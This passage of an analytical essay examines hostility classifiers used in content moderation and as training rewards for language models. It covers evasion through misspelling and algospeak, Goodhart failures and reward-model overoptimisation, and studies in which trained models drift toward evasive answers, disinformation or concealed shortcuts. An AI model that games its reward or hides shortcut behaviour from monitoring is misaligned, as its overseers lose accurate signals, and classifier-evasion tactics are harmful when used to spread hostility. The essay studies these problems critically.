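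Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, are more hopeful about adaptation. In their model, people exaggerate to follow a harmful trend, and moderation holds them back. With a single scale of harmfulness, a user whose honest view is at x chooses the position z that maximises

e·z − c(z − x)²

where e is the reward for following the trend and c is the cost of departing from one's own view. Without moderation, the best choice is z = x + e/(2c). If e and c are both 1, a user with an honest view at 0.4 posts something at 0.9. If the platform blocks everything above 0.7, the same user posts at exactly 0.7, which is closer to what they think.

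Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that a platform should set its threshold near the scores of many posts, while limiting the share it blocks. They also count it as a benefit when people whose honest view would score above the threshold tone it down to avoid being blocked. That is reasonable if the score measures harm accurately, as they assume. With a faulty classifier, a user could lower a post's score from 0.9 to 0.7 by replacing a few words, and the posts crowded just under the threshold would be as hostile as before. The experiments used only synthetic data, so they can't show how often this would happen.

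### How a classifier changes its own data

A classifier that people adapt to soon faces texts unlike those it learned from. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give this problem its name and a mathematical form. Ordinary training looks for settings θ that make few errors on a fixed collection of data. In performative prediction, the data depend on the settings, so the quantity to minimise is

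PR(θ) = the average error of θ on D(θ)

where D(θ) stands for the texts people write once a classifier with settings θ is in use. Strategic classification is a special case.

The usual response is to retrain the classifier on recent posts, so each new version fits the posts people wrote in response to the previous one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles if the error function has a suitable shape and a small change in the classifier causes only a small change in the data. If either condition fails, retraining may never settle.

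Hostile language probably fails the second condition, because a small update to the classifier can make people suddenly drop an expression. Suppose that hostile writers start calling city people "the pool crowd". The platform retrains the classifier to flag the phrase, and the writers switch to "the sprinkler set". After a few months, only swimmers still write "the pool crowd", so a classifier trained on recent posts learns that the phrase is harmless, and the hostile writers can use it again. Meanwhile, the classifier flags gardeners who use "the sprinkler set" innocently. Developers can slow this cycle by keeping old posts in the training data, but then the classifier wrongly flags swimmers' posts for longer.

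Even when retraining settles, the result may not be good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a review of the field, distinguish learning from steering. A platform learns when it reduces its errors by getting better at telling posts apart, and steers when it reduces them by pushing people towards posts that are easier to classify. If everyone who writes in an unusual way gives up, the error rate falls, which would look like a success to someone who considered only accuracy.

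### Who can afford to adapt?

Some people can reword their posts more easily than others, and this can make a classifier's flags less reliable even if the classifier never changes. In an invented example, a classifier flags 80 hostile posts by practised publishers and 20 harmless posts in a minority dialect. The publishers then reword 60 of their posts so that they pass, while the other writers, who don't know what set off the flag, carry on as before. Harmless posts now make up half of those flagged, up from 20%.

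| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts flagged | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Total flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Harmless share of flags | 20% | 50% |

The platform could announce that flagged content has fallen by 60 per cent even if publishers changed only their wording. In that case, there is as much hostility as before, and half of the people the platform still penalises did nothing wrong.

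The table would look the same if the publishers had made all 60 posts less hostile. A rising share of false positives or a falling number of flags therefore can't show whether publishers are gaming the score or improving their posts. To find out, someone has to read the posts that now pass.

In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study a classifier that has to apply the same rule to two groups, one of which always finds it harder to change its features. They prove that the best rule for whoever runs the classifier wrongly rejects some members of that group and wrongly accepts some members of the other. This happens even if the designer knows how hard it is for each group to change its features.

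Hu and colleagues show that helping the disadvantaged group to adapt can reduce the errors. In some cases, though, the designer responds by changing the rule, which leaves both groups worse off. For example, if a platform taught dialect speakers how to get past its classifier and then tightened the threshold because more posts were passing, those speakers might do extra work without any benefit.

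### Altered spelling and substitute words

The earliest evidence concerns toxicity. Within days of the launch of Perspective's public demonstration in February 2017, engineers at the University of Washington reported that misspelling an insult or adding punctuation to it could sharply lower a comment's score. In one case, adding a single letter lowered the score from 84 to 20 per cent, though any reader would still recognise the insult. A change that worked in one sentence often worked in others, so people could share what they had found and save others the effort of finding it. The engineers also found that negating an insult didn't lower the score, so a misspelled insult could then score lower than a statement that the insult was untrue.

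Jigsaw has changed Perspective since then. In a later study reported by Electronics360, researchers at Aalto University in Finland still fooled all seven hate speech detectors they tested with simple changes to the text, and a combination of such changes worked on the updated Perspective. Those detectors are now several years old, and altered spelling is probably a much smaller problem for current language models. Replacing a word with another is harder to deal with, because the new word may also have an innocent meaning.

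On TikTok this practice has produced a vocabulary called algospeak, in which people write "unalive" for "kill", for instance. The interview study *You Can (Not) Say What You Want* describes creators who use it to avoid moderation they consider unjust. A companion study found that they mostly use it for harmless but apparently unwelcome subjects. So adaptation can also be unequal in the opposite direction from the invented example, because people whom a classifier treats unfairly can become very good at avoiding it. But the companion study also found that algospeak often makes good content harder to produce, a difficulty that people whom the classifier never flags don't face.

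The vocabulary also has to keep changing. "The platform learns", the researcher Daniel Klug says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, and people then move on to new codes, images or gestures. iMEdD Lab's *How journalism tiptoes around algospeak's grocery store* reports that this has begun to affect news publishers too. Readers of a report on suicide or sexual violence may get a euphemism where they need the plain word.

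Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, found that heavier disguise makes a message harder to detect but also harder to understand, though they tested this on language models and not on people. This limits how much disguise a writer can use. A political campaign that wants to reach millions of strangers can't use a code that only its supporters know, but a group whose members already share the code can use it.

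### Self-censorship

Writers adapt to their beliefs about a classifier, and those beliefs may be wrong. For *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024) surveyed 627 people in Britain who post on TikTok. About 13 per cent said the platform had removed something of theirs, and 14 per cent thought it had limited the reach of a post. On average, respondents leaned towards believing that the algorithm censors posts about minority experiences and social justice movements, even though they didn't think TikTok's published rules forbid such posts.

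These beliefs didn't closely follow people's own experience. Non-binary respondents were more likely than men to think that the algorithm censors posts about social justice, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they reported losing such posts. With only 24 non-binary people in the sample, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. Still, it makes sense that people form their views from what others say, since platforms rarely explain why a post reached nobody.

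The anthropologist Kendra Calhoun uses the term "linguistic self-censorship" for the creative language people use to try to fool moderation algorithms. She told the University of Illinois News Bureau that TikTok's moderation practices disproportionately affect users who are already marginalised. Some people may also censor themselves by not posting at all. If someone never writes a post about racism because they expect a classifier to penalise it, an audit will find no misclassified post. Correcting the classifier wouldn't help this person unless they heard about the correction and believed it.

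### Fear and coded politics

Hostile writers who can do without insults don't need misspellings to disguise them. Some use political code, or "dog whistles", such as the remark about Bodrum and hospital queues that POLAR's labellers recognised as an attack on immigrants. Fear speech, a related and better studied form, presents a group as a threat to the reader's safety or way of life, often in mild words and with something like an argument.

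Saha, Garimella and colleagues (2023), in *On the rise of fear speech in online social media*, studied it on Gab, a network with very little moderation. People labelled about 10,000 posts, of which some 1,800 contained fear speech and 4,000 hate speech. One typical post described asylum seekers marching through Mexico as an invading force that the army should stop. These are the average toxicity scores from Perspective:

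| Type of post | Average score |
|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.69 |
| Fear speech | 0.51 |
| Normal | 0.47 |

No threshold on this scale would separate fear speech from normal posts well. Saha and colleagues also write that fear speech has almost no toxic content, but its average score of 0.51 is hard to reconcile with that. The scores more likely overlap because the normal posts were rude too, since the team had picked posts for labelling by keyword. The labels are also unreliable, as agreement between annotators was low (a kappa of 0.34).

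The team then trained its own classifier and compared 479 users who posted a lot of fear speech with 483 who posted a lot of hate speech. The fear-speech users had more followers and held more central positions in the network. Of their followers, 21 per cent never posted either kind, compared with 18 per cent of the hate-speech users' followers. An earlier study of political WhatsApp groups in India, *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (2021), likewise found that fear speech was less toxic than hate speech, and that it spread further and lasted longer than other messages.

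Saha and colleagues suggest that heavy moderation of hate speech drives people to subtler techniques such as fear speech. Their data can't support this, because writers on Gab had little moderation to avoid. People seem to write fear speech because it persuades. The study does show that people can attack a group in ways that a toxicity score largely misses, and that these attacks can attract a bigger audience than open abuse.

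A good classifier of divisive content should close part of this gap, since it is meant to detect groups being set against each other rather than rude words. Some fear speech would still be very hard to flag. One popular post on Gab reported that a Sudanese migrant had killed a woman at a church in Tennessee and complained that the media were silent. A classifier strict enough to catch it would probably also flag a lot of ordinary crime reporting.

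### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

The best-known case of producers following a ranking does not involve a hostility classifier. In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents, describes the point system. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment or a reshare with text 30. Facebook then adjusted the points according to how close the people involved were.

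The formula counts insulting and kind comments equally if they are long enough, so a post that angers people can outscore one they like. In an invented example, a photograph of a village fair gets 300 likes and 4 substantial comments, for 420 points. A post asking whether city people should pay for the water they waste gets 20 likes and 40 substantial comments, most of them furious, for 1,220 points.

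Publishers noticed the effect within months. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official that the most divisive material was doing best. One example was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. Peretti said that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

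Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. According to an internal report of April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative. Parties in Spain said they tried not to attack opponents harshly, but that in the end "you use what works". Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

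All of these people had reasons to blame Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, and a party that has turned nasty would rather blame an algorithm than its own judgement. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. The change didn't favour every partisan outlet, since Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, lost 46 per cent of its traffic over the same period.

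Outside data are consistent with the complaints but don't establish the cause. About 14 months after the change, Nieman Lab reported that articles on abortion, religion and guns had risen on Facebook and that angry reactions dominated many pages, but warned that this might have happened anyway. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes the work of researchers who concluded that the new ranking may have doubled the shares of local Republican parties' posts relative to those of local Democratic parties, but who acknowledged that the cause is hard to establish.

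Still, publishers and parties in several countries independently described the same response, and some of them were admitting to something unflattering, so it is fairly safe to believe that they changed what they produced, and that they did so within about a year. They changed the substance of their posts as well as the vocabulary. That gives some hope for a ranking that penalises divisiveness, because the same publishers might drop their attacks if attacks stopped increasing their reach. But hostility was an easy way to do well under Facebook's formula, since anger brings comments. Producers can easily avoid a penalty on a classifier's score by rewording their posts, so they could adapt to it just as closely without becoming any less hostile.

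### When feedback makes people more civil

The experiment with rebukes for racist slurs on Twitter showed that some people become more civil when somebody objects. Twitter also tested an automatic prompt that asked people to think again before they posted something its software judged offensive. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022) report in *Reconsidering Tweets* that people who received prompts posted 6 per cent fewer offensive tweets than a control group, and that the effect extended beyond the tweets that had triggered a prompt.

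Six per cent is a modest gain, but it came from a prompt that people could ignore. A prompt also gives writers little reason to cheat, because they can dismiss it and post an insult unchanged. On a platform that demotes insults, they have to disguise the insult to reach an audience. This is an argument for showing writers their scores privately before using the scores to decide whose posts get read.

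Neither experiment fully separates improvement from gaming. Someone who removes a slur may still express the same contempt, and software that counts offensive tweets will miss some that people reworded. The prompts also relied on a toxicity classifier, so a dialect speaker could regularly be asked to reconsider friendly remarks.

### Rewriting with AI tools

In Hardt and colleagues' game, the outcome depends on how much effort a change takes, and with language models, rewording takes very little. A campaign can ask a model for twenty versions of an attack, run them through a classifier and post the one with the lowest score, without needing to know why it scored lowest.

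Easy rewriting with chatbots could also help people whom classifiers treat unfairly. Someone whose posts in African American English keep getting flagged can have a chatbot put them into standard English. The flags would stop, but the writer would have given up their own dialect to make up for a fault in somebody else's software. Rewriting would also hide the fault, since the posts that reveal it would disappear from the data.

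AI tools can adapt to audiences as well as to classifiers. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over simulated voters and social media users. For the election task, a model wrote competing messages for a real candidate on the basis of the candidate's biography. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 voters with different personalities, who commented on the messages and chose between them. Training then made messages like the winning ones more likely. In the version shown below, the models also learned to predict the voters' comments. GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful features before and after:

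| Share of messages with the feature | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populist rhetoric (elections) | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The trained models beat their untrained versions in 53 to 55 per cent of the election contests. Both models produced more populism and disinformation after training, even though El and Zou had told them to stay truthful. One trained model wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our constitution", which would probably count as partisan animosity on the AAPA scale.

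El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6 per cent more disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which is a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent in the table. Llama's social media posts contained less disinformation after training. The voters were simulated, and El and Zou checked only the sales version of the task with real people, who preferred the trained model's product descriptions in 56 per cent of cases. The election results are therefore decent evidence that training made these two models slightly more populist, but weak evidence about real voters.

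The experiment did not penalise divisive messages. If a campaign trained its model both to please voters and to keep a classifier's score low, the model would still be rewarded for hostility that voters liked, as long as it used wording the classifier missed.

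## Why is a training reward harder on a classifier than an audit?

An auditor only has to measure a classifier's errors, whereas training can reward a model for exploiting them. Suppose a classifier adds 0.25 to the score of any political text, hostile or not. An auditor who discovers this can subtract the 0.25. A language model rewarded for low scores can cut 0.25 from its score by avoiding politics, even if its political answers were never hostile.

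### What goes into a score

It helps to write the score s of a text x as a sum of four parts:

s(x) = h(x) + t(x) + d(x) + e(x)

Here h is true hostility between groups, t is what the classifier adds because of the topic, d is what it adds because of the dialect, and e is everything else, including random noise and any hostility the classifier misses. No real classifier computes these parts separately, and in practice they interact, but the sum is close enough to show how using a classifier as a training reward differs from using it for an audit.

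In an invented audit, two feeds have average scores of 0.30 and 0.22. In the first feed, 60 per cent of posts are political and 10 per cent are in African American English. In the second, 40 per cent are political and 20 per cent are in the dialect. By scoring harmless posts, the auditor has found that political content raises a post's score by 0.25 on average and the dialect raises it by 0.10. The difference in topic therefore widens the gap between the feeds by 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, and the difference in dialect narrows it by 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. The real gap in hostility is therefore about 0.04, half the raw gap of 0.08.

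Random noise in a classifier's scores almost disappears when an auditor averages them. If noise typically moves a single score by 0.2, it moves the average of 10,000 posts by about 0.002. The auditor can also have people label a random sample of posts to estimate the classifier's average error. With 2,000 labelled posts and a typical error of 0.3 per post, that estimate has a margin of error of about ±0.013. This only works if the labels are sound, which is doubtful for posts in dialect, where labellers' mistakes cause much of the classifier's error.

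An audit's corrections only have to be right on average, and they apply to posts that people wrote without the classifier in mind. Training has neither advantage. The reward is −s, where s is the classifier's score, so a fall of 0.10 in the score raises the reward by the same amount whichever part it comes from. Suppose an answer scores 0.70, made up of 0.30 for hostility, 0.25 for topic, 0.10 for dialect and 0.05 for noise. Avoiding the topic raises the reward almost as much as removing all the hostility. Switching to standard English raises it by another 0.10 without making the answer any less hostile.

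A developer could subtract estimates of t and d before using the score as a reward. That would help, but politics may add 0.10 to one answer's score and 0.40 to another's, even if it adds 0.25 on average. Subtracting 0.25 from both leaves errors of −0.15 and +0.15, and training then favours answers like the first. The correction would have to be right for each answer, including kinds of answer that didn't exist when the developer estimated it.

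### The optimum of training with a penalty

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training doesn't ruin its other abilities. Let p0(x) be the probability that the starting model gives answer x to a question, and p(x) the probability after training. Training then tries to minimise

(average of s(x) under p) + λ · KL(p‖p0)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p(x)/p0(x)) over the trained model's answers. It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the model concentrates on answers that used to be rare. The weight λ sets how heavily change is penalised, so a smaller λ means more pressure.

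The best possible result is

p*(x) = p0(x) · exp(−s(x)/λ) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. With the definition of p*, the quantity to minimise becomes λ · KL(p‖p*) minus a constant. A divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so the minimum is at p = p*.

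Dividing the formula for one answer, a, by the formula for another, b, gives

p*(a)/p*(b) = p0(a)/p0(b) × exp((s(b) − s(a))/λ)

Training depends only on the differences between the scores of possible answers to the same question, so an error that adds the same amount to every score cancels out. If a user asks about abortion and every answer scores 0.25 too high, training is unaffected. The error becomes harmful when some answers can avoid it, for example by not mentioning abortion.

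### The water tax again

Suppose that users ask a chatbot whether a new water tax is fair to farmers. Its answers fall into four types:

- substantive: it sets out what the tax costs farms and what the money pays for
- openly hostile: it calls city people parasites
- evasive: "There are many views on this, and it's a personal matter."
- politely hostile: "Some people know what water is for. Others have pools to fill."

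The table below uses invented numbers to show each type's score and its share of the answers in the starting model and at the optimum for three values of λ.

| Answer | Score | Start | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 0.30 | 70% | 66% | 23% | 2.5% |
| Openly hostile | 0.90 | 10% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Evasive | 0.05 | 18% | 28% | 72% | 94% |
| Politely hostile | 0.10 | 2% | 3% | 5% | 4% |
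| Average score | | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

Light pressure (λ = 0.5) removes about seven tenths of the open hostility and reduces the share of substantive answers by only four percentage points. Little open hostility is then left for stronger pressure (lower λ) to remove, so nearly all further reward comes from replacing substantive answers with evasive ones. Evasive answers score 0.25 better than substantive ones, which multiplies the odds of an evasive answer over a substantive one by 1.6 at λ = 0.5, 12 at λ = 0.1 and 148 at λ = 0.05.

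Politely hostile answers survive because the classifier gives them lower scores than substantive ones. At λ = 0.05 they outnumber substantive answers. Among answers that address the question, the hostile share falls from 15 per cent at the start to 8 per cent at λ = 0.5, then rises to 17 and finally 61 per cent. The average score falls throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady progress.

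The topic error causes most of the damage. If substantive answers scored 0.05 instead of 0.30 and nothing else changed, about 78 per cent of answers at λ = 0.1 would be substantive, 20 per cent evasive and 1 per cent politely hostile, and almost none would be openly hostile.

Under very strong pressure, the type with the lowest score comes to dominate, however rare it was at first. In the table, that type is evasion. If the classifier scored polite hostility at 0.02 instead of 0.10, its share would reach 16 per cent at λ = 0.05 and 69 per cent at λ = 0.01. A rare blind spot hardly changes an audit's result, because it affects few texts, but it can determine the outcome of training.

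### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimising a proxy breaks its connection to the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. All four can occur in the water-tax case.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Choosing low-scoring answers selects partly for low hostility and partly for errors that happen to lower the score. If hostility and error are independent and normally distributed, and hostility accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in scores, then when the score falls by 0.10, hostility is expected to fall by only 0.06. The score overstates the improvement, but this is harmless because more pressure still reduces hostility. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this appears to be the easiest kind of failure to overcome, because Bayes' rule can correct for it. An auditor's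 corrections do much the same.

Extremal failure occurs when optimisation pushes texts into a range where a classifier's score no longer means what it did before. A low score on an ordinary comment about a tax usually means that somebody made a calm point, but on a heavily trained model's answer it usually means that the answer makes no point at all. The classifier's training data may contain few such answers, because people rarely post a comment just to decline to give an opinion.

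In a causal failure, optimisation changes something that accompanies the goal but doesn't cause it. Anger at a political dispute can produce both political words and hostility, so the two occur together in the data, but deleting the political words doesn't make anyone less hostile. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), says that training against a model's written signs of shortcuts cut shortcut-related terms by 61 per cent, while features of its solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common.

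Adversarial failure requires someone with different aims. A campaign against city people could fill web forums with politely worded contempt. A chatbot that learned from those forums might then start with 10 per cent politely hostile answers instead of 2, and fewer substantive ones. After training at λ = 0.1, the politely hostile share would be 21 per cent instead of 5. The campaign would need a good guess about what the classifier misses, but not access to it.

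The trained model could be the adversary if it pursued its own aims and manipulated the score to serve them. Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme also includes the "cobra effect", named after a story in which colonial officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. In training, the developer similarly offers a reward and gets whatever earns it, though the model doesn't need to have a plan in the water-tax case.

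### Overoptimisation curves

In the water-tax case, suppose a substantive answer is worth 1, an evasive one 0 and a hostile one of either type −1. As λ decreases, the average value rises from 0.58 at the start to a peak of about 0.62 near λ = 0.8, then falls to 0.61 at λ = 0.5, 0.18 at λ = 0.1 and slightly below zero at λ = 0.05. If a developer gave hostility more weight, the peak would come later, but the value would still rise and then fall.

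Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such curves for general reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label pairs of answers to general instructions. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

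They applied pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the best proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

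The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Doubling β halves both the distance to the peak and its height. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxy models and more labelled comparisons gave better results, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more. Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to extremal failure, and part of the shortfall in early gains to regressional failure. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial failure and warned that the formulas might stop holding once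 models were capable of it. This warning matters more now because today's models are far more capable.

The KL penalty didn't change the gold score at a given distance from the starting model, so it worked like stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings. If the result holds for a classifier of divisive content, choosing λ carefully can prevent the worst results, but it can't correct a faulty score.

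Later work has mostly supported the rise-and-fall pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, with diminishing gains. This result comes from a calculation by Gao and colleagues, who assumed that α and β stay constant from round to round and did not test this experimentally.

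Later work suggests that decline is not inevitable. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) separates a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Which one occurs depends on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) reports a similar finding for training with a KL penalty. If very large errors are rare enough, relaxing the penalty can keep improving the true result. If they are too common, a model can get an enormous reward while being no more useful than before. Very large errors appeared to be rare enough in the reward models the paper examined.

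Strong pressure ruins the water-tax answers even though the classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, which seems safe by this standard because no error can exceed 1. The ruin happens because the errors fall mainly on substantive answers, so they are not independent of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence in its formal account, which makes its approach more relevant to a classifier with a topic error. A developer who trained on log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit, would also lose the cap on error size.

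Other recent papers study how much optimisation pressure to apply. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which overoptimising a faulty reward must make results worse. Its method, HedgeTune, looks for the best amount of pressure when choosing among a model's answers and did significantly better than ordinary best-of-n.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, link the amount of pressure to the amount of data. They conclude that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

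√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, more pressure brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. If the formula is taken literally, 500 times as much data, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, justifies only about twice the divergence and raises the achievable gain by about 40 per cent.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on data over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The formula fitted very well with clean labels and slightly less well when about a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest proxy with noisy labels, log M fitted marginally better than its square root. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the gain grows slowly with more data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The researchers also selected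 or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model, and no people judged the results.

More labels don't remove mistakes that the labellers share, such as rating political or dialect texts too harshly. A developer who increased the optimisation pressure because the dataset had grown would increase the effect of those mistakes on the model being trained.

### From one answer to a divided population

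Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments leave out another gap, between the labels and what people want. This gap is wide for divisive content because a classifier scores one text at a time, while polarisation is a property of a population and depends on who reads the texts, how often they read similar ones and what else they see.

The same words can affect readers differently. A calm case for a water tax may reassure people in the city and infuriate a farmer whose well has run dry. A classifier that sees only the text gives it the same score for both. An answer that explains the other side's reasons has to mention the other side, so it may score as more divisive than an evasive answer even if it makes readers less hostile.

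Repetition matters more for a chatbot than for a person. A few hundred people may read a farmer's sly remark about swimming pools. If a chatbot answers ten million questions about the tax and 4 per cent of the answers are politely hostile, it makes such remarks 400,000 times, perhaps in nearly the same words. A slant too slight for any reader to notice in one answer may still shift opinion over thousands. Scoring the answers one by one can't detect this cumulative effect, because each answer is almost harmless.

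Readers can also go elsewhere. Suppose that 1,000 people ask about the water tax, that 40 per cent of those who get an evasive answer search online instead, and that half of these find a hostile post. With the shares from the worked case, the totals are:

| | Start | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile answers from the chatbot | 120 | 57 | 49 | 38 |
| Hostile posts found elsewhere | 36 | 56 | 144 | 187 |
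| Total | 156 | 113 | 193 | 225 |

The chatbot's answers become less hostile at every step, but under strong pressure its users encounter more hostility than they did at the start. This result depends heavily on the invented figure of 40 per cent. If only 10 per cent searched elsewhere, the total hostility users encounter would stay well below its starting level. A developer would need to know what users do after an evasive answer, which the classifier's scores don't measure.

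Field experiments like the one on X measure the effect on people directly, but they are far too slow to score every answer, as training requires. Hiding most AAPA posts for a week warmed feelings by only about two degrees, so the effect of a single text is far too small to detect.

### When a flawed reward still helps

A flawed score can still be a useful reward if it ranks the model's current answers roughly in order of quality. The formula for the optimum makes this exact. If v(x) is the true value of an answer and pressure is 1/λ, a small increase in pressure changes the average value at the rate

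−Cov(v, s)

where Cov is the covariance, measured on the answers the model gives at that level of pressure. More pressure helps as long as better answers tend to have lower scores, and it does harm once they tend to have higher ones.

With the values used for the curve, the correlation between value and score in the water-tax case is −0.41 at the start, so training helps. At λ = 0.5 it is +0.25. The classifier hasn't changed, but most of the openly hostile answers have gone. The remaining differences in score are mainly between substantive and evasive answers, which the classifier ranks the wrong way round. So a good result on social media posts, or on the model's answers before training, can't show that the score remains a good guide later.

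The condition is easier to meet if the errors are random or affect all answers to a question equally, and if the optimisation pressure suits the amount of data. It also helps if the developer can accept losing what training removes. Evasion may be acceptable in a chatbot that books train tickets, which doesn't need to discuss politics, but it would defeat the purpose of one that explains politics.

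Whether the reward helps also depends on the starting model. If only 1 per cent of its answers were openly hostile and 79 per cent were substantive, with the other shares unchanged, value and score would be positively correlated before training began, so the reward that helps a model with 10 per cent open hostility would make this one worse from the first step. With these values, the break-even point is about 4 per cent open hostility, so the case for training on such a score is weakest for a chatbot that is already rarely hostile.

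## What happened to language models trained or filtered with such scores?

Language models that developers steered with toxicity scores became less toxic but got worse at handling African American English and text that mentions minorities. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2021 and concerns models far weaker than today's. Research on political text is newer, but much of it audits finished models and doesn't show which part of their training caused their behaviour.

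### Steering GPT-2 away from toxicity

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, less toxic:

- DAPT trains the model further on harmless comments only.
- PPLM trains a toxicity classifier on the model's internal activity, then adjusts that activity towards a lower score while the model writes.
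- GeDi combines the model's probabilities for the next word with those of a smaller model that has learned from harmless comments.
- Output filtering has the model write ten continuations and keeps the one that a toxicity classifier scores lowest.

All four methods depend on the same labelled data from Civil Comments, and only DAPT retrains GPT-2. Output filtering is best-of-n sampling with n = 10.

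To find out what else changed, the researchers measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. If the model gives each word a probability p based on the words before it, the perplexity of a text of n words is

exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n)

Lower perplexity means that a model predicts a text better. A model that gave each word in the text a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20.

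The test texts included harmless tweets in African American English and versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, so a difference in topic can't explain the results. Another set of harmless tweets contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

Perplexity rose on toxic tweets, as intended, but it also rose on harmless ones. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities.

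The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. As the researchers strengthened GeDi's steering, this ratio rose to almost 400. One would expect a rise this steep if stronger pressure multiplies the effect of a fixed error in the score.

Perplexity rises very quickly when a model gives some words almost no chance of appearing, so a ratio of 400 doesn't mean that the model's writing was 400 times worse. At GeDi's default setting, perplexity was nearly infinite, so the team used a setting a hundred times weaker to compare the methods.

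Human judgements are easier to interpret. Crowdworkers saw the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and compared each method's continuations with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods produced less toxic text, but the writing was usually worse. More than 80 per cent of the workers found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the prompt, and only DAPT avoided a loss of fluency. Quality was lower on every measure for prompts in African American English, and continuations from all four methods tended to change the subject. One of GeDi's continuations read "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

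Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments, in which dialect and mentions of minorities correlate with the label "toxic". This is an inference, since they didn't repeat the experiment with corrected labels, but it is a good one because four quite different methods shared both the labels and the fault. The move from news comments to tweets may also have contributed, but it would affect both dialects.

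This kind of steering can also make a chatbot avoid a subject altogether. Xu and colleagues mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.
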